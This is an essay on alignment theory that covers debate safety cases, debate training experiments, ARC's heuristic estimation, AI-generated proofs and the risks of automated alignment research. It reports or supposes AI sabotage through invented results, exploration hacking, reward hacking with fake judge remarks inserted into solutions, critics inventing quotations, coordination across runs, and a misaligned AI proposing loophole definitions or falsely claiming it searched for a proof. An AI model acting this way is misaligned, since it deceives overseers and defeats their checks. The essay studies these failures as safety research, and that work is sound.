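UK AISI's safety case for debate shows how much of the argument a proof can supply. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own research. Their worry is that the agent will sabotage the work, for example by inventing results. The agent runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the data centre. During training, and again while the agent is in use, two copies of the model debate its answers and a simulated human judge picks the winner. Each of the four claims in the safety case combines proof with other evidence:

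| Claim | What a proof or calculation can support | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | Such strategies exist and need only a realistic amount of computing | Training has found them, and neither debater is holding back |
| Debaters who play well are wrong on at most a small fraction ε′ of questions | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | Examining every argument would lead to the truth, and people judge the final small questions well |
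| The error rate stays below ε in use | Regular retraining limits the total loss | The company retrains often enough |
| An error rate of ε can't cause a disaster | Enough bad actions in one run are very unlikely | Sabotage really takes that many, and separate runs can't coordinate |

The theorems about prover-estimator debate, which bear on the second claim, compare debate with a calculation too large to run, which would write out every argument and counterargument and ask a person about every detail. A proof can show that debate gives almost the same answers as this calculation, but not that those answers are true. Experienced researchers often sense that a project will fail without being able to argue for it step by step, and a debate made of such steps might leave out what they know. A dishonest debater could also use one word in two senses in different branches of its argument, and a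 judge who saw only one branch wouldn't notice. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. They offer no evidence yet for stability, the condition that small errors don't change the final answer.

The third claim relies on retraining. Suppose the company retrains the agent every k decisions, no single decision can cost more than ρ, and the agent errs on a fraction ε′ of cases even when it plays well. Over T decisions, its total loss compared with a perfectly aligned agent is at most ρk√T + ρε′T, ignoring constant factors. With ρ = £100, k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, the bound averages £11 per decision over the first 10,000 decisions and £1.10 over the first 100 million. If one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ would be enormous and the bound would be useless. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to low-stakes uses, in which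 a disaster would take many bad actions.

If sabotage takes 50 bad actions and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, a 1% error rate would produce about ten bad actions per run, and 50 would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent. But an agent that made no errors in nine runs and 100 in the tenth would also have an average error rate of 1%. Resetting the data centre makes it harder to plan across runs, although Buhl and colleagues concede that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

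They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify releasing a finished system. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, because UK AISI wrote it before anyone had built the agent and used it to choose research problems.

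### Does debate help a weaker judge?

Training on debates can work only if the debates help the judge. The early experiments used questions from QuALITY, a reading test about long passages, and in 2022 short debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Julian Michael's team in 2023 and Akbir Khan's in 2024 hid the passage from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. Judges then did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. Khan's team also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to win such debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

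The comparison with consultancy was not quite fair at first. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions an AI judge that believed the consultant about 90% of the time, though debate kept its advantage when researchers trained a better judge. A more serious problem is that debate helped less when the judge could also read the passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that this suggests some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than checking it. In 2024 Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind tested weak judges on mathematics, coding, logic and image problems with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The theorems are about checking, so these results are more relevant to them than the earlier successes.

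Also in 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write solutions that a small verifier model could check. The setup resembles an interactive proof, but they trained the models more for clear reasoning than for true conclusions.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them.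 Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test in advance whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge does.

In these experiments, a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing. That fits the idea that a judge can check an error more easily once someone has pointed it out. The experiments don't test the more powerful part of the theory, in which debaters split a question repeatedly until the judge has only a tiny piece to decide.

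People may be harder to help than models because they bring beliefs of their own. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 participants to judge claims about little-known science and technology. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same. But 57.6% is not much better than chance, and a developer who trained a model on such verdicts would often reward the wrong answer. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

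The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. When several copies of one model deliberated, a minority that was right gave way more often than a minority that was wrong. In more varied panels, the wrong minority gave way more often. The debate theorems require judges' errors to be merely random, and these results suggest that whether they are depends heavily on the choice of judges.

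### Training that stops in the wrong place

The theorems guarantee correct answers only at a global equilibrium, where no change of any size would raise a debater's reward. The safety case therefore needs training to reach a global equilibrium, but training can get stuck at a local one, where no small change helps. This can happen because training changes a network's weights in small steps, each of which tends to raise its reward. Suppose a debater wins 60% of its debates by bluffing and would win 80% with careful, honest arguments, but would win only 50% with a mixture of the two. Every small step away from bluffing lowers its reward, so training leaves it bluffing.

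Developers can recognise a local equilibrium because further training stops raising the reward. Buhl and colleagues have little evidence that it is also global, beyond the existence of efficient algorithms for games small enough to write out as a table. They consider exploration hacking the main danger. For example, a model that wanted to keep bluffing could avoid ever trying an honest argument. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that debater was probably already playing well. But the opponent may be a copy of the same model, so it could hold back too. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

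Two debaters that train at the same time may also keep cycling through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that learns to beat rock with paper will face an opponent that learns to beat paper with scissors, and so on. Each may win half the games throughout, so a steady win rate doesn't show that either has settled on a strategy.

#### The Google DeepMind experiment

The best evidence on these questions comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model wrote solutions and, in a second role, criticised them. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and stayed fixed throughout training. The researchers used the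 correct answers only to measure what the trained model had learned.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting fake remarks from the judge or the critic. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, roughly the best that any judge could achieve, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the stability matters more because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

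This fits the theory, since a solver has less to gain from cheating when its opponent has a reason to expose errors. The critic's behaviour fits less well. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to at most 150 words. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. They also used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. This critic learned slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise errors accurately. Debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which may not hold when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

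To see whether training had settled, the researchers matched the solver from each stage with critics from slightly earlier and later stages. At first, later versions beat earlier ones. After about 40% of training, neither role was clearly improving, and the researchers saw no clear sign of cycling. This is reasonable evidence of a local equilibrium. Yet the model was capable of 77.3% accuracy, so debate had settled on less accurate solutions than the model could produce. Either training had missed a better strategy or the judge wouldn't have rewarded one, and the experiment doesn't show which.

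Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, with or without a critic, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test. A model with a misaligned aim from earlier training might be much more persistent than one that had only been told to answer wrongly, and it might have a reason to hold back.

#### Bad rules and weak models

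Poorly chosen debate rules can produce dishonest critics even when the solutions improve. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes debates between copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, with an 8-billion-parameter judge, on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a longer version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. The researchers blame the rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection and spoke last. Honesty was not the critic's best strategy in this game, so training that reached the equilibrium wouldn't have made it honest. The researchers had completed only one run of each version,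 so the improvement in the solver is less certain than the fault in the rules.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic has to improve along with the solver. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* used sampling instead of training. It drew 50 solutions to each of 28 questions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 50 critiques of each solution, then used a weaker model's scores to favour the most successful solutions and critiques. Adding a critic generally produced more accurate solutions than relying on the judge alone, but favouring the strongest critiques made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. The results probably differ because long training gives the solver time to learn how to beat a fixed critic, while choosing among a few dozen samples does not. If so, sampling, which takes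 less compute, can help researchers discard bad rules but may miss problems that appear only in long training.

Prover-estimator debate is the protocol with the strongest answer to obfuscated arguments, but it has had the weakest test. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to use it to debate reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover hardly changed, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way networks learn. They deny that scale explains it, though they list small models and shallow debates as limitations. They also trained the estimator on labels from another AI model instead of using the theorem's payoffs, and they included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The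 experiment therefore provides little evidence about obfuscation, but it shows that the protocol needs models that can break an argument into sensible parts, which much larger models do far better.

### Working from the weights

All these experiments test models by their behavior, so a model that behaved well only during training could pass them. ARC wants to estimate from the weights how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if nobody has ever seen it do so. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

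Its estimates use heuristic arguments, which can be checked but are not proofs, because they rest on the presumption that some quantities are unrelated. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example about prime factors. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. Suppose someone wants to estimate the average score of all the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, and checks 1,000 of them at random, finding 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A heuristic argument gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004, on the presumption that the unchecked scores are unrelated and cancel out. The second estimate is much better, since the true average is very close to zero.

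The presumption could be wrong, but ARC believes that whenever a heuristic argument fails, someone could point out the reason, and an estimator could use it as "advice" to correct itself. The method appeals to people worried about deception because it never assumes that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its seen behaviour, and a deceptive model is dangerous because the two differ.

ARC expects an algorithm, rather than a person, to use its explanations to make the estimate. According to *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could therefore be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Most interpretability research, by contrast, tries to give people a partial understanding of a network.

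### The no-coincidence conjecture

The approach assumes that surprising behaviour has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar idea, the no-coincidence principle. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman turned this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone.

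Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has the property P(C) if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives the circuit and an advice string π, such that:

- for every circuit C that has the property, some π of polynomial length makes V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

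The property is surprising because a circuit that scrambles its inputs like a random permutation would almost never have it. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about e^(−1,024), or roughly 10^(−445). Some circuits have the property for simple reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten zeros into ten ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it, and that a short string can describe this structure well enough for V to check.

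The 99% figure allows V to make some mistakes. If V could never accept a circuit that lacked the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think this is false. With the weaker requirement, π only has to be a good heuristic argument. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, accepts reading the 99% as a share of either all random circuits or only those without the property. The two versions are equivalent if the property is very rare, and he thinks ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the property were more common.

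The conjecture still appears to be open as of December 2026. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a further assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. A counterexample to any of those versions would therefore show that either the conjecture or the assumption is false. Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it, because there may be no way to rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. Researchers could still find a particular V that seems to work. If the conjecture is false, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

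Even if every circuit has an explanation, finding it could be computationally infeasible. The kind of scrambling that defeats efficient backdoor defences could also stop anyone from recovering a network's explanation from its finished weights. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director says good explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

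### Estimating rare outputs

The 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* covers attempts to estimate the probability of outputs too rare for random sampling to catch. The methods used information from inside the network and beat random sampling on small language models, which were transformers with one to four layers. That same year, the Alignment Research Center made outperforming random sampling the central goal of its research, as it explains in *Competing with sampling*.

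The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had its clearest success with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer of these simple networks multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and, in the version ARC tested, replaces negative results with zero. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how to estimate such a network's average output without running it. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs, then calculates an approximate distribution for each layer from the one before. In a wide random network, each sum combines many almost unrelated numbers and nearly follows a bell curve, so the algorithm only has to track small deviations from that curve.

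For a network of fixed depth with n units in each layer, sampling to an accuracy of ε takes time proportional to n²/ε². ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², provided that ε is at most about 1/n. The theorem guarantees an advantage only for sufficiently wide networks, so the researchers also tested their algorithms on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. In some cases the algorithms matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but they often took longer to run than sampling because ARC has made no serious attempt to optimize them for the hardware.

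The algorithm did even better on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N samples would need, it sometimes estimated probabilities as low as 1/(100N) to within 30%. If N is a million, an event that rare happens once in 100 million runs. ARC also used its estimates to train a small network to imitate another, though this didn't work better than ordinary training. ARC eventually wants to train models to avoid disasters that never occur in their training examples.

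These networks have about 330,000 weights each, and a model with a trillion has three million times as many. The main obstacle, though, is that the networks were untrained and their inputs were random numbers. Training creates structure that a nearly bell-shaped distribution doesn't capture, and the algorithm would need advice about which parts of that structure to track. ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find and use such structure. So Zac Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that model weights are intractable to reason about still holds for the networks people use.

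A method for trained networks would also need a description of the inputs they will receive and a mathematical definition of a catastrophe. ARC is willing to learn the description from samples because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to appear good when evaluated. It has spent little time on how to define good and bad outcomes. ARC's director puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

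## Can theory be produced in time, and can AI produce it?

Theorems about how to oversee superintelligent AI will be most useful before anyone builds it, but theorists usually work slowly. Seven years passed between the first paper on debate and a protocol designed to avoid obfuscated arguments. Some problems take much longer. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers in 2009, and it stayed open for 17 years until an AI proved it in November 2026 (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*).

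### How fast AI is moving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. At this rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in the two years that Resolution expects to take to reach full size.

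The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at METR's rate, an error of that size changes the date at which models reach any given horizon by only about four months.

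It is less clear how well the horizons predict performance on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam finds the gap is growing. Theorists may therefore have more time than METR's trend suggests.

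However, AI is also speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Theorists who keep to their old pace will fall further behind.

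### Why theory might suit automation

Resolution proposes that AI do much of the theoretical work, and its main reason is that people can filter out false progress more easily in theory than in experiments. Suppose AI agents try 1,000 ideas for making a model safer, and ten of them work. An experiment that wrongly passes one bad idea in 20 will pass about 50 bad ideas along with the ten good ones. If the agents instead make 1,000 attempts to prove a theorem, and a proof checker such as Lean examines each one, only valid proofs will pass, however many attempts the agents make. Researchers can therefore run many lines of work at once without reading all the failures.

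This advantage is greatest for fully formal proofs, but Resolution also plans to use AI for informal mathematics, in which no program checks every step. It thinks even a "pseudo-proof" is worth hundreds of experiments. That seems generous, because informal proofs can contain errors that are hard to spot. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three AI-generated manuscripts in algebraic geometry, none of them formalised, because of a sign error. Resolution intends to have models from different families check each other's work and to test theories with experiments, which are useful checks but weaker than Lean's.

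Resolution expects its automation to resemble how programmers now work with coding agents, with people and machines gradually building something large together. This requires a lot of computing power, which is one reason for the size of its grant. It may also require good security, because Resolution expects AI companies to restrict access to some of their most advanced models.

### Two results from November 2026

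The standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 mathematicians had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof starts by assuming a faster algorithm exists. This algorithm could then compress a certain kind of network repeatedly until it was smaller than a proved minimum size, which is impossible, so no faster algorithm exists.

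People made their main contributions after the AI had made its own. OpenAI had released the faster method in early October, for matrices of complex numbers. Rafael Pass then found an independent proof. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result to every number system in which division works, and showed that this type of method could not bring the exponent below 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the method and wrote out a concrete version. After the November proof, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean files, and they passed two separate checkers.

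*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians noticed the proof also settled how large a circuit must be to test whether all the items in a list are different. Nobody at OpenAI had spotted this.

The other result concerns minimum spanning trees, which connect every point in a network using links with the smallest total length or other weight. An example is the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Computer scientists already had an algorithm whose running time grew almost in proportion to the size of the network, and another whose running time grew exactly in proportion but which relied on random choices. For decades they looked for an algorithm that was as fast without randomness. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one on 23 November. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes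 their statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using an OpenAI model called 6.2 Astra. The researchers checked the work, then simplified and clarified it. Before the end of the month, another AI-assisted paper, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), had cited their algorithm.

These results strongly support part of Resolution's case. AI can find new ideas in complexity theory as well as fill in details, and it can do so far faster than people. But both problems had precise statements that experts had agreed on for decades. Some problems in alignment theory, such as the no-coincidence conjecture, are equally precise, and AI might settle them soon. Many others still need to be stated precisely.

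### What a proof checker misses

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement it was given, not whether that statement is the right one. Maier points out that OpenAI's formal version of the matrix theorem does not allow algorithms to divide, but the paper's version does. The difference hardly matters here, because Strassen showed in 1973 that algorithms can generally avoid division without changing the exponent. But to judge this, a reader has to notice the difference and know Strassen's result.

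Alignment theorists have a harder task because there is no agreed definition of honesty or harm. A theorem can also be correct but use the wrong model. For example, the proof checker Lean would accept Carroll's theorem about linear contracts, even though the theorem leaves out severe sabotage. A checker would have rejected the flawed proof in the early preprint on prover-estimator debate, but it would not have supplied the better definition of stability.

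Assumptions can also turn out to be false. Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a well-known assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. AI can therefore weaken old guarantees as well as produce new ones.

Resolution acknowledges that today's models lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) similarly describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers, so developers can train models on them.

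Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests included open-ended tasks, such as designing new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation is like choosing a definition, since both require deciding what is worth measuring. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This gap may not last, as Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

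### Errors that nobody notices

Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, co-founders of Resolution, are betting on automation, but they also co-authored the most detailed warning about it, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them.

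One plan is for each generation of AI agents to help align the next. The agents and their human colleagues produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers release the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. Mistakes can build up over successive assessments. If each assessment had a 5% chance of containing a serious error that nobody noticed, and the errors were independent, there would be only about a 60% chance that the first ten assessments were all free of such errors.

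Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Proving a theorem is crisp, but deciding what a test of honesty shows about a model's behaviour after release is fuzzy, and people may be consistently wrong about it. Combining evidence is also fuzzy, because papers can rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, just as studies can rely on the same dataset.

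Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. An agent can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more research than people have time to read. Eventually some of their arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

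Scientists usually correct errors of judgement by building on an idea until it fails. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct their errors this way, because an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.

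Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, and neither is ready. Developers could train agents on tasks that are easier to judge and hope the skill carries over, or use scalable oversight to judge the hard tasks directly. Existing forms of debate lack a good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are related. Relying on AI to complete the theory of debate is also circular, since people may need that theory before they can trust AI's research.

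This argument is weaker against theory than against automated experiments, because a proof checker can remove one large source of error. Bowkis and colleagues also note that a safety assessment is easier to put together when it depends on fewer pieces of evidence. A theorem could replace a large collection of experiments with a short list of assumptions, although checking those assumptions against a real network is also a fuzzy task.

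The paper deliberately leaves out sabotage. A misaligned AI could not get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could suggest definitions with convenient loopholes. It could also claim to have looked for a proof and failed, and a checker can't confirm that it tried its best. This matters most for impossibility results, because a misaligned AI might prefer people to keep using a safety method that doesn't work.

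### Why a theory conference wants authors on video

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs, though Lean had certified some. One result settled the unique games conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI and had to ask a model to work out what one of its main components was meant to do.

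STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response to such work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* states that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers were worried about three consequences:

- The committee might receive too many papers to discuss them properly. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC has since listed 1,665. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, every member would have about 50 to read.
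- Authors from outside the field might not know its standards, and so might submit mediocre papers that an experienced theorist would have held back.
- Speakers might be unable to answer basic questions about their own results, which would defeat one of the main purposes of meeting.

STOC's *Call for Papers* therefore limits each author to five submissions, requires every author to be human, and makes names and papers public. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. The organisers call all these rules experiments.

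If Lean has checked a proof and the theorem's assumptions hold exactly, a developer can rely on the theorem after reading only its statement, which may be short even when the proof runs to hundreds of pages. But Resolution expects to use theorems whose assumptions don't strictly hold. To judge how much of such a guarantee survives, someone has to know where the proof uses each assumption and how badly a small violation would damage the conclusion. STOC's videos test for roughly this kind of knowledge. AI could help explain a proof, as it did for Moshkovitz, but the reader would then have to judge whether the explanation was right.

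### Are human theorists still worth funding?

The spanning tree problem shows why a funder might now spend less on theorists. Moshkovitz worked on it for about two years, and then AI supplied the main ideas for a solution. A two-year grant to solve a well-defined problem could easily pay for work that a later model will do in days. ARIA cancelled its machine learning competition for much the same reason.

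Many mathematicians reply that people will still have plenty to do. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes a summary of a report by Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which expects people to remain essential for choosing questions, providing key ideas, judging reliability and developing understanding. The claim about key ideas already looks doubtful, given how Khanna and colleagues found their own. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, accepts that AI is producing beautiful new ideas and that mathematicians won't be able to keep up, but still thinks the world needs many more mathematicians.

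The better reason to fund theorists is that the rest of their work becomes more valuable when AI can produce proofs quickly. If AI can prove 100 theorems in the time that one used to take, a researcher can get 100 times as much out of a good definition, or waste just as much effort on a bad one. Somebody also has to work out which theorems are relevant to real networks and explain those theorems to the engineers who train the networks. Academics have rarely been rewarded for such work. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving researchers credit for new and compelling explanations, much as they have been given credit for new proofs. A funder could do this immediately by paying for explanations and for tests of assumptions.

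AI companies will not necessarily produce this theory themselves. Aaronson reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same famous conjecture in complexity theory on the same day in November. A charity has little reason to pay for more work on problems that attract this much attention. Unsolved questions about debate or stability are less famous, and the companies may not work on them unless somebody states them clearly and pays for the computing time.

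Both answers can therefore be right, but about different kinds of work. Grants for solving problems that someone has already stated precisely have lost much of their value, except where they pay for AI to solve them. That weakens the case for the Alignment Project's separate grants to specialists. Grants for formulating problems and checking assumptions have become more valuable, at least for now. Models may become good at this work too, and a funder could decide to wait for them. But if that happens only shortly before superintelligence, people will have little time to use the results and will have to rely on AI's judgement about what makes AI safe.

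## How far the three disciplines have taken up the work

AI can now supply many proofs, but people still have to choose the definitions and check the assumptions. Grant applications, conference papers and new institutes give only a rough idea of how many theorists are interested in this work.

### Applications and awards

The Alignment Project's first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI. AISI staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the ability of the team. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, about one in 13 of the original applications. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports that the winners came from only eight countries. This may be partly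 because some backers, such as Canada's, fund research in their own countries.

Many researchers will clearly apply for money to work on alignment, but it is less clear how many are theorists, because experimental projects were also eligible. The best evidence of unused capacity is the 41 shortlisted teams that received no funding. UK AISI had already judged their ideas worth developing, so a larger fund could probably have supported some of them.

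UK AISI's announcement doesn't divide the 60 awards by discipline. It describes three of them. Brooks describes four more, TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, adds one, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* adds two. These ten fall roughly into four groups:

| Main field | Projects |
|---|---|
| Economics and game theory | Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on rules and incentives for AI; Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak on misalignment, robustness and trust; Zhijing Jin on guarantees for groups of AI agents |
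| Statistics | Linglong Kong on whether corrective training can be a trustworthy safeguard; Bei Jiang on estimating the risk of very rare failures; John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Ben Van Roy on the data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences |
| Theory of training | Van Roy on how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system; Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli on a training method with more predictable results; Yonatan Kahn on simulated particle-physics data as a test of how networks learn |
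| System design | LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, on a "Scientist AI" in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them |

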